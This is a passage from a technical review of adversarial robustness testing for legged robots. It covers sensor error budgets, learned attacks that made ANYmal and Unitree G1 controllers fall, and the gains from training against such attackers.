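If the mapping software levels its height map with the same false tilt, the map shows ground 1 m ahead too high or too low by tan 3° × 1 m = 5.2 cm, and ground 2 m ahead by 10.5 cm. The error at 1 m is almost a third of a typical 17 cm stair riser. Comparing the map with the tilt reading would not expose the fault, because a level robot on a flat floor would have the same tilt reading, height map and joint angles as a robot standing parallel to a 3° slope.

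### Limits on the rate of change

Shi and colleagues let the tilt error change by at most a tenth of its 3° maximum per 0.02 s control step, or 15° per second. The error therefore takes at least 0.2 s to go from zero to 3° and at least 0.4 s to go from −3° to +3°.

Without a limit on how fast the error can change, an attacker could flip it from −3° to +3° between two steps. The tilt reading would swing at 300° per second while the gyroscope showed no such motion. An estimator would not normally produce that sequence, because it finds the tilt mostly by adding up the gyroscope's readings and correcting the sum gradually. The errors measured on ANYmal did not often change sign either, whereas an attacker trained without a smoothness requirement learned to jump between the extremes.

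The limit also ties the size of an error to its speed. An error that rises and falls in a steady zigzag with period T can reach at most 15 × T/4 degrees:

| Period of the error | Largest size under the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.8 s or longer | 3° |
| 0.5 s | 1.9° |
| 0.2 s | 0.75° |
| 0.04 s (sign flips every step) | 0.15° |

An attacker can therefore still use the full 3° against slow body motions, the ones that were dangerous for the pendulum. Training noise that changes at every step seldom contains such slow errors. *Quadruped Agile Locomotion* (Ziegltrum, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds this per-step noise to the tilt reading of a Go2, with a standard deviation of about 1.4°.

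*A Proprioceptive-Only Benchmark for Quadruped State Estimation* (Nisticò, Soares and colleagues, 2026) reports a rotation error of about 0.57° per metre walked, from tests of three estimators on a 296 m outdoor recording. At 1 m/s, that is 0.011° per control step if the error builds up evenly, so the 0.3° limit in the ANYmal attack is about 26 times looser. The average smooths out slips and hard landings, when the error probably changes fastest, so the right limit lies somewhere between the two values. Testing at 0.1° and 0.3° would show whether the result depends on the limit.

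### Velocity

*GAIT* (2026) compares velocity estimates with motion capture on a real Unitree Go1, a small quadruped. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in m/s for a standard filter, which fuses inertial and leg data, and for the paper's own neural network. A slip occurs when a foot that the software treats as planted moves faster than 0.5 m/s.

| Surface | Filter, whole walk | Filter, during slips | Network, whole walk | Network, during slips |
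|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Slippery plate with powder | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Pebbles and loose planks | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Foot slip can plausibly cause errors of these sizes. A common method, described by Nisticò and colleagues, computes the body's velocity from each planted leg and averages the results. If a trotting robot has two feet down and one slides at 0.5 m/s, the average is off by 0.25 m/s. A humanoid on one foot has no second leg to average, so the whole 0.5 m/s could enter the estimate. The error lasts as long as the slide, so it is a short-lived bias rather than noise.

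The commonly assumed training noise of ±0.1 m/s per axis has a typical size of 0.10 m/s over all three axes. That matches the network's error on rubber but is less than half of the filter's error on the slippery plate. The filter's error rose to 0.42 m/s when the Go1 paced, moving both legs on one side together. In the simulated dancing in *CoCo-InEKF*, a filter that used a simple rule to estimate foot contacts was off by 2.7 m/s, so it had stopped working. Nisticò and colleagues list 0.87 m/s for all three estimators, but their text describes the estimated velocities as closely matching the truth, so that number is a poor basis for a budget.

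An error in estimated velocity does not directly affect controllers that do not take velocity as an input. It can still affect them through the position estimate, because an error of 0.25 m/s over a 0.2 s slide shifts the height map by 5 cm.

### Drift in height maps

A height map is affected only by the drift that accumulates between storing a point and using it. For ground 1 m ahead, that is the drift over roughly 1 m of walking. Nisticò and colleagues measured a drift of 4 to 7 cm per metre, all directions combined, depending on the estimator.

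Estimation errors can be larger when a robot climbs. *Proprioceptive Simultaneous Base and Terrain Elevation Estimation for Legged Robot Locomotion* (2026) reports a test in which a Unitree G1 humanoid's body rose by 37 cm and a standard filter overestimated its height by 17.7 cm on average, about one stair riser. Estimating the terrain and the body's height together cut the error to 1.1 cm. The tilt estimates from the two methods looked the same, so an accurate tilt estimate does not imply an accurate height estimate.

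Drift depends as much on the estimation software as on the robot. *Four Simple Proprioceptive Estimators for Legged Robots* (2026) reports vertical errors from 0.25 m to 7.9 m for seven estimators on the same corridor recording. A drift budget therefore has to be based on the estimator that will run on the robot.

Mapping programs correct part of the drift. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) shifts the whole map up or down by its average difference from the newest depth data, but describes this as insufficient for significant drift. *Perceptive Mixed-Integer Footstep Control for Underactuated Bipedal Walking on Rough Terrain* (2025) instead moves the map to match the height of the foot on the ground, because hard footfalls can make vision-based corrections fail. Both methods correct only vertical errors. If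 a map is 5 cm too far forward, the heights on a flat floor remain correct, but every cell within 5 cm of a stair edge is wrong by the full 17 cm step height. A budget that limits only vertical error, to 5 cm, would miss this case, so it also needs a limit on horizontal shift.

### Depth noise, mounting errors and missing pixels

A stereo depth camera finds distance from the shift d, in pixels, between its two pictures of the same point: z = f·B/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the spacing of the lenses. A small error δd in the shift gives a distance error of about

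δz = z² · δd / (f·B)

so doubling the distance quadruples the error. Take a camera with lenses 5 cm apart and an image 848 pixels wide that covers 87°. Its f is about 447 pixels, and an error of a tenth of a pixel gives 0.45 cm at 1 m, 1.8 cm at 2 m and 4.0 cm at 3 m. *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (2025) found the same pattern for Intel's RealSense D435, a camera that many robots carry. It did well at close range and worsened quickly beyond 3 m, where the D455 model did better.

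A depth error along the camera's line of sight causes a smaller error in height. For a camera 0.5 m above the floor and a point on the floor 1 m ahead, the height error is 0.5/√(0.5² + 1²) = 0.45 times the depth error, so a depth error of 2.2 cm causes a height error of 1 cm and a horizontal error of 2 cm.

Mounting errors are constant and can be larger than the noise. On an AGIBOT humanoid, *OmniCalib* corrected the chest camera's position in the design model by 9.8 mm and its angle by 0.93°. It corrected the angles of the wrist cameras by 1.25° and 1.74°. An error of 0.93° makes ground 2 m ahead appear 3.2 cm from its true position. A second calibration of the chest camera, with printed markers, differed from the first by 7.2 mm and 1.0°, so the uncertainty in the correction is about as large as the correction itself. Ziegltrum and colleagues vary the simulated camera's position with a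 standard deviation of only 1 mm.

Reflections change the scale of the problem. Tsai (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, measured a D435 on a mobile robot near polished floors, glass walls and sunlit tiles:

| Glare | Missing pixels | Pixels with false spikes | Typical depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0.5% | 2.2 cm |
| Mild | 18.5% | 9.4% | 18.5 cm |
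| Severe | 45.2% | 27.6% | 84 cm |

The robot did not have legs, and a walking robot's camera shakes more and often points at closer ground, so the percentages may not carry over exactly. Still, a shiny floor needs a very different depth error budget from a clean one. The budget for a shiny floor should also allow missing pixels in connected patches, because a reflection covers an area. It should let these patches appear suddenly, because the rate limit that makes a tilt attack realistic would exclude real depth faults.

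### Delay

Few studies of walking robots measure the total delay from camera to network, but the update rate gives a lower bound. A map that refreshes 30 times a second is up to 33 ms old before any processing, and a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 3.3 cm in that time. At the same frame rate and speed, the robot would travel 7 to 13 cm during the simulated image delays of two to four frames mentioned earlier. The state estimator's computing time hardly matters, because Nisticò and colleagues measured it at 0.012 to 0.58 ms per update.

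Delay also produces errors in body readings. If the body pitches at 1 rad/s and the tilt reading is 20 ms old, the reading is off by 1.1°. The error is proportional to the speed of rotation, so it oscillates with the gait.

### Choosing the limits

For a robot walking at about 1 m/s on a floor without glare, the measurements suggest the following starting error budget. The gyroscope entries are based on assumptions.

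| Reading | Constant | Slowly changing | New at each step | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 1° on humanoids | none | 0.1° | none |
| Rotation rate | near 0 | near 0 | 0.2 rad/s | none |
| Tilt | 1°, within the 3° total | up to 3° in total, 0.3° per step | 0.1° | none |
| Velocity | none | 0.15 m/s, or 0.3 m/s in a slip | 0.1 m/s | none |
| Height map | 1 to 2 cm per metre ahead | 4 to 7 cm per metre walked, in any direction | 1 cm | unseen cells |
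| Depth image | 1° of camera angle | none | 2 cm at 2 m | 1% of pixels |

Some of the limits on an attacker should be linked. An error in the tilt estimate also makes the map levelled with it wrong, so an attacker who can set the two errors separately can produce combinations that no fault would cause. ANYmal's errors only peaked near 3°, so allowing 3° for a whole run permits more error than was measured. A second limit on the average size of the error, such as 1.5°, would prevent this.

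A fragile controller passes if the attacker's budget is too tight, and almost any controller falls if it is too loose. When Shi and colleagues scaled the tilt error, the ANYmal controller withstood the attack at 2° and fell at 3°, so it would have passed under a budget taken from a slightly better estimator. A fall within a tight budget is therefore strong evidence of a weakness, and survival of a determined attack within a loose budget is good evidence of robustness. The other two outcomes are weak evidence. Because nobody knows the exact limits, it is more informative to scale the whole budget up in stages and report the smallest scale at which the robot falls, alongside the errors measured on the floors where it will work.

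## Making a real quadruped fall with small tilt errors

Shi and colleagues at ETH Zurich presented their attack on ANYmal at Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2024. Earlier work on attacking legged robots had only altered the joint torques of the simulated Ant body. Shi's group trained an attacker in simulation, within limits based on field experience, and then used it against a real robot, apparently the first such test on a walking machine.

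Shi and colleagues mainly targeted the perceptive controller of Miki and colleagues, which Team CERBERUS had used when it won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, the US defence research agency's competition for robots in underground environments. Shi and colleagues describe the controller's failures in the field as rare, which made it a demanding target.

### What the attacker could change

The attacker is a neural network with three hidden layers. It receives the same 341 numbers as the controller, so it needs neither the controller's weights nor facts that only a simulator has, such as the friction of the floor. At every control step it sets values in up to three channels:

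| Channel | Limit | Largest change per step (0.02 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed command | ±0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Turning command | ±0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s |
| Error in roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° | 0.3° |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N | 1.5 N |

None of these limits is extreme. The tilt limit matches the peak error the group measured on flat indoor ground, and 15 N is about 3 percent of a 50 kg robot's weight. The foot forces represent stumbling and slipping.

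Only the tilt channel is a sensor error, because the controller is supposed to follow its commands. The group included commands in the attack because they regard hazardous ones as a main source of failure, along with sensor noise and outside disturbances. Nobody can reproduce the foot forces accurately on a real robot, so the hardware attack used only commands and tilt errors, a total of six numbers per step.

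### The attacker's reward

With the weights that the group used to cause falls, the attacker's reward at each step is

−1 + 0.1 · g_z + 0.05 · (ω_x² + ω_y²) + 5 · Σ max(0, |τ_j| / τ_lim,j − 1)

The −1 applies until the robot fails. g_z is the component of the gravity vector along the robot's own vertical axis, which is −1 when the robot is upright and rises as it tips over. ω_x and ω_y are the roll and pitch rates, τ_j is the torque at joint j, and τ_lim,j is that joint's recommended torque limit.

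The first term pushes the attacker to make the robot fall quickly. With a discount γ of 0.99, it adds up to −100 if the robot never falls and to about −39 if the robot falls after one second. On its own, it would give the attacker little guidance early in training, because every sequence that leaves the robot standing earns the same penalty. The other three terms reward partial progress. A roll rate of 2 rad/s adds 0.2 to the reward at that step, and a single joint working 20 percent above its limit adds 1.0, which cancels the first term's penalty for that step.

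The group removed parts of the reward to find out which ones mattered. With the full reward, training settled after 240 iterations. Without the terms for tilt and shaking, the attacker still learned to topple the robot but took 650 iterations, and without the torque term it took 720. Without the −1, it never succeeded. That makes sense because an attacker rewarded only for shaking and straining the robot stops collecting reward when the robot falls.

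To stop the attacker from jumping between the extremes, as it did under plain reinforcement learning, the group subtracted a penalty on its weights from its objective:

λ · ‖θ₁‖ · ‖θ₂‖ · … · ‖θₙ‖

where θᵢ is the table of weights in layer i, and its norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any one row. For a network of this type, the product of the norms caps how strongly the output can react to the input. If two layers have norms of 2 and 1.5, a change of at most 0.01 in every input can change no output by more than 0.03. The penalty doesn't limit change over time directly, since joint speeds in the input can jump when a foot lands. The fixed limit of a tenth of the range per step covers that case.

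### Why reversing the controller's reward failed

The learned attackers on the MuJoCo bodies received the controller's reward with the sign reversed. The ETH group tried this too, using the reward that Rudin and colleagues had designed for walking, but after 320 iterations the attacker could not make the robot fall.

They trace the failure to the attacker's loss of reward after a fall. A walking reward includes penalties, such as those for high torques and poor speed tracking, so a robot that stumbles along can receive a negative reward at every step. An attacker with the reversed reward gains at each of those steps, but gets nothing after the robot falls. Suppose a stumbling robot loses 0.2 per step. At γ = 0.99, an attacker that keeps it stumbling collects a discounted total of 20, while one that topples it after a second collects about 8. As this predicts, the attacker in the experiment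 made the robot track its commands poorly and strain its motors.

A later attack on a simulated ANYmal used the reversed reward, and its clearest effect was again on speed. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the controller's reward was forward speed minus a torque penalty. The attack cut speed by 23 percent, from 3.97 to 3.05 m/s, and reward by 37 percent. The paper also reports more falls, but those figures are harder to trust than the speeds because it counts falls per control step, and at the reported rate an unattacked Aliengo, another quadruped in the tests, would fall about every two seconds.

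### The fall at 3 degrees

On flat ground, ANYmal lost its balance both in simulation and in reality when an attacker controlled its commands and could add tilt errors of up to 3°. To protect the hardware, an early stop ended each real run just before the robot hit the ground. When the group scaled the tilt errors down to at most 2°, the robot kept walking in both settings. They don't report the number of hardware runs, so the experiment shows that the real robot can fall this way but not how often it does.

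They also trained attackers on every combination of channels. Within the limits in the table above, no attacker toppled the robot with commands alone, tilt errors alone or foot forces alone, but attackers using any two channels or all three did. The 3° result therefore applies to tilt errors combined with awkward commands, not to tilt errors alone. Changing commands may make the robot shift its weight and place its feet differently, which would leave less margin for a wrong correction, but the group did not isolate a cause.

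In simulation, an attacker that received the terrain data turned the robot towards the edge of a flight of stairs and then made it fall there. On flat ground, it attacked at once without turning the robot. With other reward weights, attackers on the command and tilt channels caused different failures, making the body strike a front leg or a knee motor exceed its torque limit when a single foot touched down. Each training run tends to settle on one strategy, so a single attacker finds only one of possibly several weaknesses.

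The group also attacked a controller with no neural network, an open-source model predictive controller on a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped. It plans its leg forces by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem with a physical model. An attack with the same limits and reward made it fail. Wrong tilt readings and awkward commands can therefore make conventional controllers fail too, although one example does not show whether they tolerate them better than neural network controllers do.

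### Random tests and human attackers

Could simpler tests have found such weaknesses? The group answered this with pushes instead of sensor errors, on the blind controller of Rudin and colleagues. The simulated robot walked forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground while forces of up to 100 N along each horizontal axis acted on its body. They compared a learned attacker with four standard tests:

- a constant push of random size and direction
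- random pushes that change every two seconds
- pushes at full force in random directions that change every two seconds
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 s

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker caused a fall every time. Zero falls in 1,000 trials implies, with 95 percent confidence, that random pushes topple the robot in less than 0.3 percent of trials. That limit doesn't apply to the worst push sequence of the same maximum size and duration.

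People did little better than the random tests. The group taught 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to use the system and gave each five minutes to topple the same simulated robot. The volunteers pushed it with joysticks, again with up to 100 N, and could overwrite its sideways and turning commands, but only three succeeded. For a fair comparison, the group trained an attacker that received no joint readings and could change its output only five times a second.

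| | Time until the fall | Roll rate during the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Volunteer 2 | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
| Volunteer 3 | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned attacker | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

The learned attacker needed about seven successive choices. Five minutes is a short time to learn a robot's weaknesses, and engineers who work with one robot for months would probably do better. This controller was also trained without random pushes, so it was an easier target than the one from the Subterranean Challenge.

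Neither comparison involved a false sensor reading. The comparisons support using learned attackers in general, but the claim that random tests would miss the dangerous tilt errors rests on analogy.

### Repairing the controller

To repair the controller, the group trained an attacker on all three channels and then resumed the controller's training in simulation from its existing weights. Each simulated robot had a 5 percent chance of facing the attacker in place of the usual random disturbances. They kept this chance low because a controller learns to move overcautiously when the attacker often succeeds.

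They then trained new attackers against the repaired controller, with tilt errors limited to 0.1°, 1°, 2°, 3° and 5°. All of them failed in simulation and on the real robot, even when an operator pushed the real robot. The group chose 5° as the upper limit of a realistic attack using expert judgement.

The repair did little harm to ordinary walking. On flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones, the average error in following the commanded speed changed by at most 0.008 m/s. Average joint torque fell by 1.76 Nm on rough ground and changed by less than 0.5 Nm on the other terrains.

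The robot quickly lost its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress with the original controller, but stayed up with the repaired one. The repaired controller also got it across slippery ditches, sand and steep stony roads outdoors. These surfaces probably increase the tilt errors, but they also make the feet slip and sink. The attacker in training had disturbed the feet as well as the sensor readings, so the improvement may have little to do with tolerating false tilt readings.

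New attackers can find weaknesses that remain after a controller is fine-tuned. In a separate test with pushes, the group deliberately trained a blind controller only on forces within 45 degrees of its forward and backward directions. The first attacker toppled it by pushing it to the left. After fine-tuning against that attacker, the controller withstood leftward pushes, but a second attacker toppled it by pushing it to the right. A second round of fine-tuning fixed that weakness too. The repaired ANYmal controller withstood new attackers, a test the blind controller failed after its first round of fine-tuning.

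However, all the re-attacks used the same training method. Andam and colleagues' comparison showed that a controller can withstand learned attackers and still lose most of its score to a different kind of attack. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they have found every weakness.

They also tested whether random disturbances in training give the same protection. They trained one controller with random pushes of up to 100 N, changing five times a second, and another without pushes. For each one, they trained an attacker and lowered its force limit until the controller could withstand it. Random pushes in training raised the force needed to make the robot fall, and fine-tuning against the attacker raised it further. The comparison again used pushes, so it supports their suspicion about slow tilt errors only indirectly.

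### How far the result reaches

The 2° result is only limited evidence that errors of that size are safe, because the group scaled down the tilt errors of an attacker trained with a 3° limit. An attacker trained with a 2° limit might have timed its errors differently and made the robot fall. For this combination of channels, the smallest dangerous error for the original controller is at most 3° and could be below 2°.

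The test also doesn't measure how often such a fall would happen by accident. Shi and colleagues call the risk in operation non-negligible because the errors are realistic in size and the weakness carried over to hardware. But ANYmal's measured error only peaked near 3°, while the attacker could hold it there indefinitely and change the commands at the worst moment. Without an attacker, a harmful error would have to coincide with a harmful command, and Shi and colleagues report that the controller rarely failed in the field.

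Tilt errors and sudden commands may coincide more often than chance would suggest, because a sudden command makes the body accelerate, and acceleration disturbs the tilt estimate. The attacker could change a speed command at up to 2.5 m/s². If the body followed at that rate, the apparent direction of gravity would shift by about 14°. A good state estimator would remove most of that shift, but the remaining error would occur at the same time as the command that caused it. Nobody appears to have measured this on ANYmal. The experiment would be useful and would need only motion capture and a joystick.

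The height map stayed correct throughout the attack, whereas a real tilt error would also have tilted the map. The robot's joint angles and the map both indicated a level body on a level floor, and only the gravity vector indicated a tilt. The controller had enough information to detect the false reading, but it still lost its balance. If the map had tilted as well, that contradiction would have disappeared, and smaller errors might have been enough to make the robot fall. Shi and colleagues expect the terrain data to be vulnerable because it contains so many numbers, but they doubt that their method is the best way to attack 208 of them at once.

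All the hardware attacks were done on flat ground, for safety. Tilt errors grow on uneven and slippery ground, and the simulated attacker used stairs to its advantage, so these tests probably understate the danger. The study covered only one type of quadruped, and other robots can fail more easily even when their sensor readings are correct. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), random changes to the speed command cut the success rate of a biped trained without an attacker to 12 percent at the highest noise level, whereas ANYmal withstood a learned attack that changed only its commands.

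Shi and colleagues did not analyse when in the stride their attacks took effect. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, nevertheless cites the study as a demonstration that attackers can systematically exploit the moments in a stride when few feet support the body. The idea is reasonable, and the attacker did receive the controller's stepping clock as an input.

### Falls and attacks on humanoids

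The closest follow-up, *Keep on Going* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, AAAI 2026), attacks two kinds of controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid, one for walking over terrain and one for copying recorded human motions such as dances. The attacker adds errors to both the controller's readings and its outputs, and it receives a fixed penalty λ for every step at which it does so, so it has to learn when to attack as well as how. In one simulated run from flat floor to stairs, it stayed idle for most of the approach, attacked for a few steps as the robot prepared to climb, and caused a fall.

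The table gives the share of simulated runs in which the robot stayed up. Random and learned errors had the same limits.

| Errors in the test | Trained without errors | Trained with random errors | Trained against the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

The middle column shows that a humanoid's controller can survive 94 percent of random tests and still fail every test with a learned attack, as in the ANYmal study. The 95.7 percent in the last column comes from a controller that had trained against this type of attacker. A new attacker trained from scratch might lower that figure, as happened with the pushes. Because the attacker also altered the outputs, the table does not show how much of the damage came from false readings.

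Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested the controllers on a real G1 on difficult terrain but did not run the attack on it. Replacing random errors in training with the learned attacker raised the success rate over 50 attempts per surface from 47 to 84 percent on stairs, from 54 to 90 percent on slopes, and from 65 to 90 percent on average across five surfaces. This result and the ANYmal repair both suggest that training against a learned attacker helps with natural difficulties, but neither provides a second hardware test of an attack on a walking robot. Fan and colleagues ran their observation attack on a real robot, but it was a wheeled one.

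Natural errors have made a real humanoid fall. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a commercial humanoid that learned a dance in simulation with the usual step-by-step noise. On hardware, the robot followed a position estimate that had drifted, so it wandered sideways and, in a dance with long phases on one leg, fell. A version trained with lasting offsets in the position reading did better on the real robot, although it scored lower in simulation (35.4 against 40.3). The walking controllers described here do not take in position directly, but the fall came from a slow error of the kind that step-by-step noise rarely produces.

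In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), several AI coding agents wrote programs that attacked a simulated G1 by sending false messages over its internal network. Another agent wrote defences, and both sides revised their code over eight rounds. The robot had to walk 3 m on flat ground. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attacks disrupted the walk. With the defence running, the robot completed only 11 of 90 walks against those same attacks.

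One attack gradually increased a false tilt reading. The defence already rejected readings beyond 0.35 rad (20°), but the smaller readings at the start passed the filter and the robot fell. When the defending agent lowered the limit to 0.22 rad (12.6°), the robot finished two of three walks. The agents' programs assumed access to the robot's internal messages, which is realistic for some machines. Benaharon and colleagues cite a disclosed flaw in the Unitree Go2 that let anyone on a neighbouring network install code without authentication.

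The tilt errors in that contest were several times larger than those in the ANYmal study. On a robot that is nearly level, a filter set at 12.6° would have accepted every false reading that toppled ANYmal.

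## Attacks on height maps and depth images

The ANYmal attack falsified tilt readings but left the height map correct. Terrain data makes up most of a perceptive controller's input, so false heights could be just as dangerous. Attacks on the height map also need a different kind of limit on the errors, because a small error in the robot's estimated position can change a few heights by a large amount.

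### What counts as a small error in a map

An 11 by 11 grid with points 10 cm apart covers one square metre and holds 121 heights. If the robot faces a 16 cm step, 55 of these points might be on the step and 66 on the floor. If the position estimate is then off by 10 cm towards or away from the step, the map shifts by one grid point. One row of 11 heights changes by 16 cm, and the other 110 heights stay the same.

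An error budget of 5 cm per height excludes this map, which ordinary drift could produce, but allows a checkerboard of +5 cm and −5 cm errors, which drift could never produce. Limiting the Euclidean length of the whole error doesn't help either, because the two errors have nearly the same length. The shifted-edge error has a length of √(11 × 16²) = 53 cm, and the checkerboard, with an error of 5 cm in all 121 heights, has a length of √(121 × 5²) = 55 cm.

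Tests with random noise also miss the shifted edge. *A Hybrid Autoencoder for Robust Heightmap Generation* (2026) reports that a humanoid controller kept walking stably with noise of up to 2 cm standard deviation on its height map. To reproduce the shifted edge, even noise of 2 cm would have to cause an error of 16 cm, or eight standard deviations, at all 11 points of a row at once.

A better description starts from the causes of map errors:

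h̃(x, y) = s · h(x + Δx, y + Δy) + b

Here h is the true height at a point, Δx and Δy are sideways shifts, b is a vertical offset and s is a scaling factor. Missing patches need a separate rule, because the software fills them with some other value. Each of these errors affects the example map differently:

| Error | Possible cause | Heights that change | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift of 10 cm | Position drift | 11 | 16 cm |
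| Vertical offset of 5 cm | Height drift | 121 | 5 cm |
| Scaling by 1.2 | Wrong distance scale | 55 | 3.2 cm |
| Missing patch of 3 by 3 points on the step, filled with floor height | Reflection or blocked view | 9 | 16 cm |

Each error needs its own limit. Shifts smaller than the grid spacing also matter. A 5 cm shift either has no effect or changes a whole row of heights by the full 16 cm, depending on where the edge lies between two grid points.

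Heyrman and colleagues already use such limits in training. Their humanoid controller receives only two patches of the map, around where a second network predicts the feet will land. This cuts the terrain input from 693 numbers to 102. The 5 cm shifts held for a whole episode move the patches sideways as well as vertically, which keeps the controller from relying too heavily on a patch's exact location. However, the controller never trains on a map that drifts while the robot approaches a step.

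This description would also make an attacker easier to train, because the attacker would choose two shifts, an offset, a scaling factor and the position of a patch, instead of the 208 separate heights that Shi and colleagues doubted their method could handle.

### The sparse attacker

Zhang, Cao and colleagues' attack on the Unitree G1 alters the height map among other inputs, but limits the change to each height separately. The attacker is penalised for each strike, so it strikes at only a few control steps, which makes it a sparse attacker. The walking controller receives 96 numbers about the body and the command, plus 121 heights from a grid like the one above, centred on the robot. A separate laptop builds the map ten times a second using data from a LiDAR on the robot's head.

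The attacker chooses 423 numbers at each step, 242 of them for the map:

| What it changes | Numbers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation rate | 3 | ±0.2 rad/s |
| Gravity direction | 3 | ±0.05, about 3° of tilt |
| Joint angles | 29 | ±0.015 rad, about 0.9° |
| Joint speeds | 29 | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Height map, scaling | 121 | 0.8 to 1.2 times |
| Height map, offset | 121 | ±2.5 cm |
| Controller's outputs | 29 | ±0.02 |
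| Motor gains k_p and k_d | 58 | 0.95 to 1.05 times |
| Motor torques | 29 | 0.95 to 1.05 times |
| Strike or wait | 1 | |

Within these limits, the attacker can make a 16 cm step look as low as 7.8 cm (0.8 × 16 − 5) or as high as 24.2 cm (1.2 × 16 + 5). The attacker cannot move the edge of the step by even one grid point, because that would require changing 11 heights by about 15 cm, and the limits allow about 4 cm at those points.

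The controller receives heights relative to the map's average height, so a vertical offset of the whole map cancels out. Moving the step edge raises the average by 1.5 cm and so changes the other 110 values by that amount. The attacker adds its errors after the average is subtracted, so it can raise all 121 values by 2.5 cm. This is impossible for a real map, whose values always average to zero. The budget therefore permits some impossible errors and excludes the moved step edge, which drift would cause.

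#### How it learns when to strike

The attacker's reward at each step is

1 · (fall) + 0.5 · (φ² + θ²) + 0.1 · (ω_x² + ω_y²) + 0.5 · v_z² − 0.1 · b

φ and θ are the body's roll and pitch in radians, ω_x and ω_y are the roll and pitch rates, v_z is the vertical speed, and b is 1 if the attacker strikes and 0 if it waits. A fall thus pays for ten strikes, or 0.2 s of continuous errors. The other terms can also cover the cost, since a roll rate of 1 rad/s earns 0.1 per step.

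The training objective raises the attacker's expected reward and lowers the controller's. Reversing the controller's reward alone had failed to topple ANYmal, and the bonus for a fall avoids that problem by rewarding the attacker for ending the run. The group used the same penalty on the network's weights as Shi and colleagues to keep the errors smooth.

The attacker receives the same inputs as the controller, plus values available only in simulation, such as the robot's true speed, its mass and the friction of the floor. To run the attacker on a real G1, someone would have to estimate these values.

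In simulation, the attacker struck more often on harder terrain, and the map may partly explain why it waited until just before the stairs to strike. On a flat floor, all 121 values are zero, so scaling them has no effect and the attacker can only use the 2.5 cm offset. Near the stairs, it can halve the apparent height of a step. But the group also attacked controllers that copy recorded human motions and receive no map, and that attacker struck more often during dances than during simple walking, so difficult balance alone can also lead to more strikes.

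#### The map's share of the damage

Controllers that had not trained against the learned attacker never survived it. This result covers both walking and motion-copying controllers, so the motion-copying ones must also have failed every time. The attacker had no map to falsify in their case and succeeded with only errors in the body readings, outputs and motor strength.

For the walking controllers, we don't know how much the height map contributed to the attack's effect, because the attacker used all its channels together. Shi and colleagues separated the effects of their channels by training an attacker for each combination. The same test on the G1 would need one attacker limited to the map and another limited to the other channels.

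#### Training against the attacker

Zhang, Cao and colleagues started with a trained controller and an untrained sparse attacker, then trained them alternately in blocks of 100 iterations. They compared this method with training against a persistent attacker, which attacks at every step. In simulation without errors, controllers trained against the persistent attacker performed worse than controllers trained with random errors, and the gap grew with the size of the errors used in training. The gap was smaller for controllers trained against the sparse attacker.

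For the motion-copying controller, raising the attacker's penalty for each strike from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced the number of strikes and improved the trained controller. Raising it to 10 nearly stopped the strikes, and the controller got worse. The ANYmal group had found a similar compromise by exposing only 5 percent of its simulated robots to the attacker.

Training against the sparse attacker also improved ordinary walking in simulation. Without any errors, the resulting controller deviated from the commanded speed by 0.19 m/s on average, compared with 0.25 m/s for a controller trained on random errors.

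On the real G1, with no attacker present, the success rates were:

| Surface | Trained with random errors | Trained against the sparse attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, 16 cm | 47% | 84% |
| Slopes, 22° | 54% | 90% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The paper describes this as a 40 percent improvement, which is a relative figure; the average rose by 25 percentage points. Zhang, Cao and colleagues made five groups of ten attempts on each surface. With 50 attempts scored as pass or fail, every percentage must be even, but five of the ten figures are odd. The exact values are therefore doubtful, though the differences on stairs and slopes are too large to be rounding errors.

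Training against the attacker helped most on stairs and slopes, where the map matters most, but these were also the hardest surfaces and had the most room for improvement. The robot had often tripped on thin ridges where two surfaces met, and some of the gain came from avoiding these falls. Such ridges barely show up in a height map, so this part of the gain had little to do with using the map better.

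### Errors in the terrain data alone

No published attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to falsify only the height map or depth image of a walking robot. The closest evidence comes from tests with random errors, which show that bad depth images alone can make a robot fail.

Wang and colleagues blocked the whole depth image of a simulated Go2, covered parts of it with large rectangles, or filled it with strong noise. These errors were far larger than any the sparse attacker was allowed to make. One comparison controller, which had learned from a teacher that always received terrain data, completed none of its 100 runs on any of five terrains, including rough but level ground, which blind controllers normally handle well.

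Smaller faults can do almost as much harm. *REDACT* (Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated Go2 on ramps, gaps, hurdles and steps. The table gives results for a common type of image network trained only on clean depth images. A run counted as a success if the robot reached all eight checkpoints, so a failure was not always a fall.

| Error in the depth image | Successful runs |
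|---|---|
| None | 85.9% |
| Independent noise on every pixel, standard deviation 15 cm | 37.3% |
| A strip 8 pixels wide, 5 to 20 cm from the camera, in 20% of images | 38.1% |
| 10% of pixels set to random distances up to 2 m | 9.3% |
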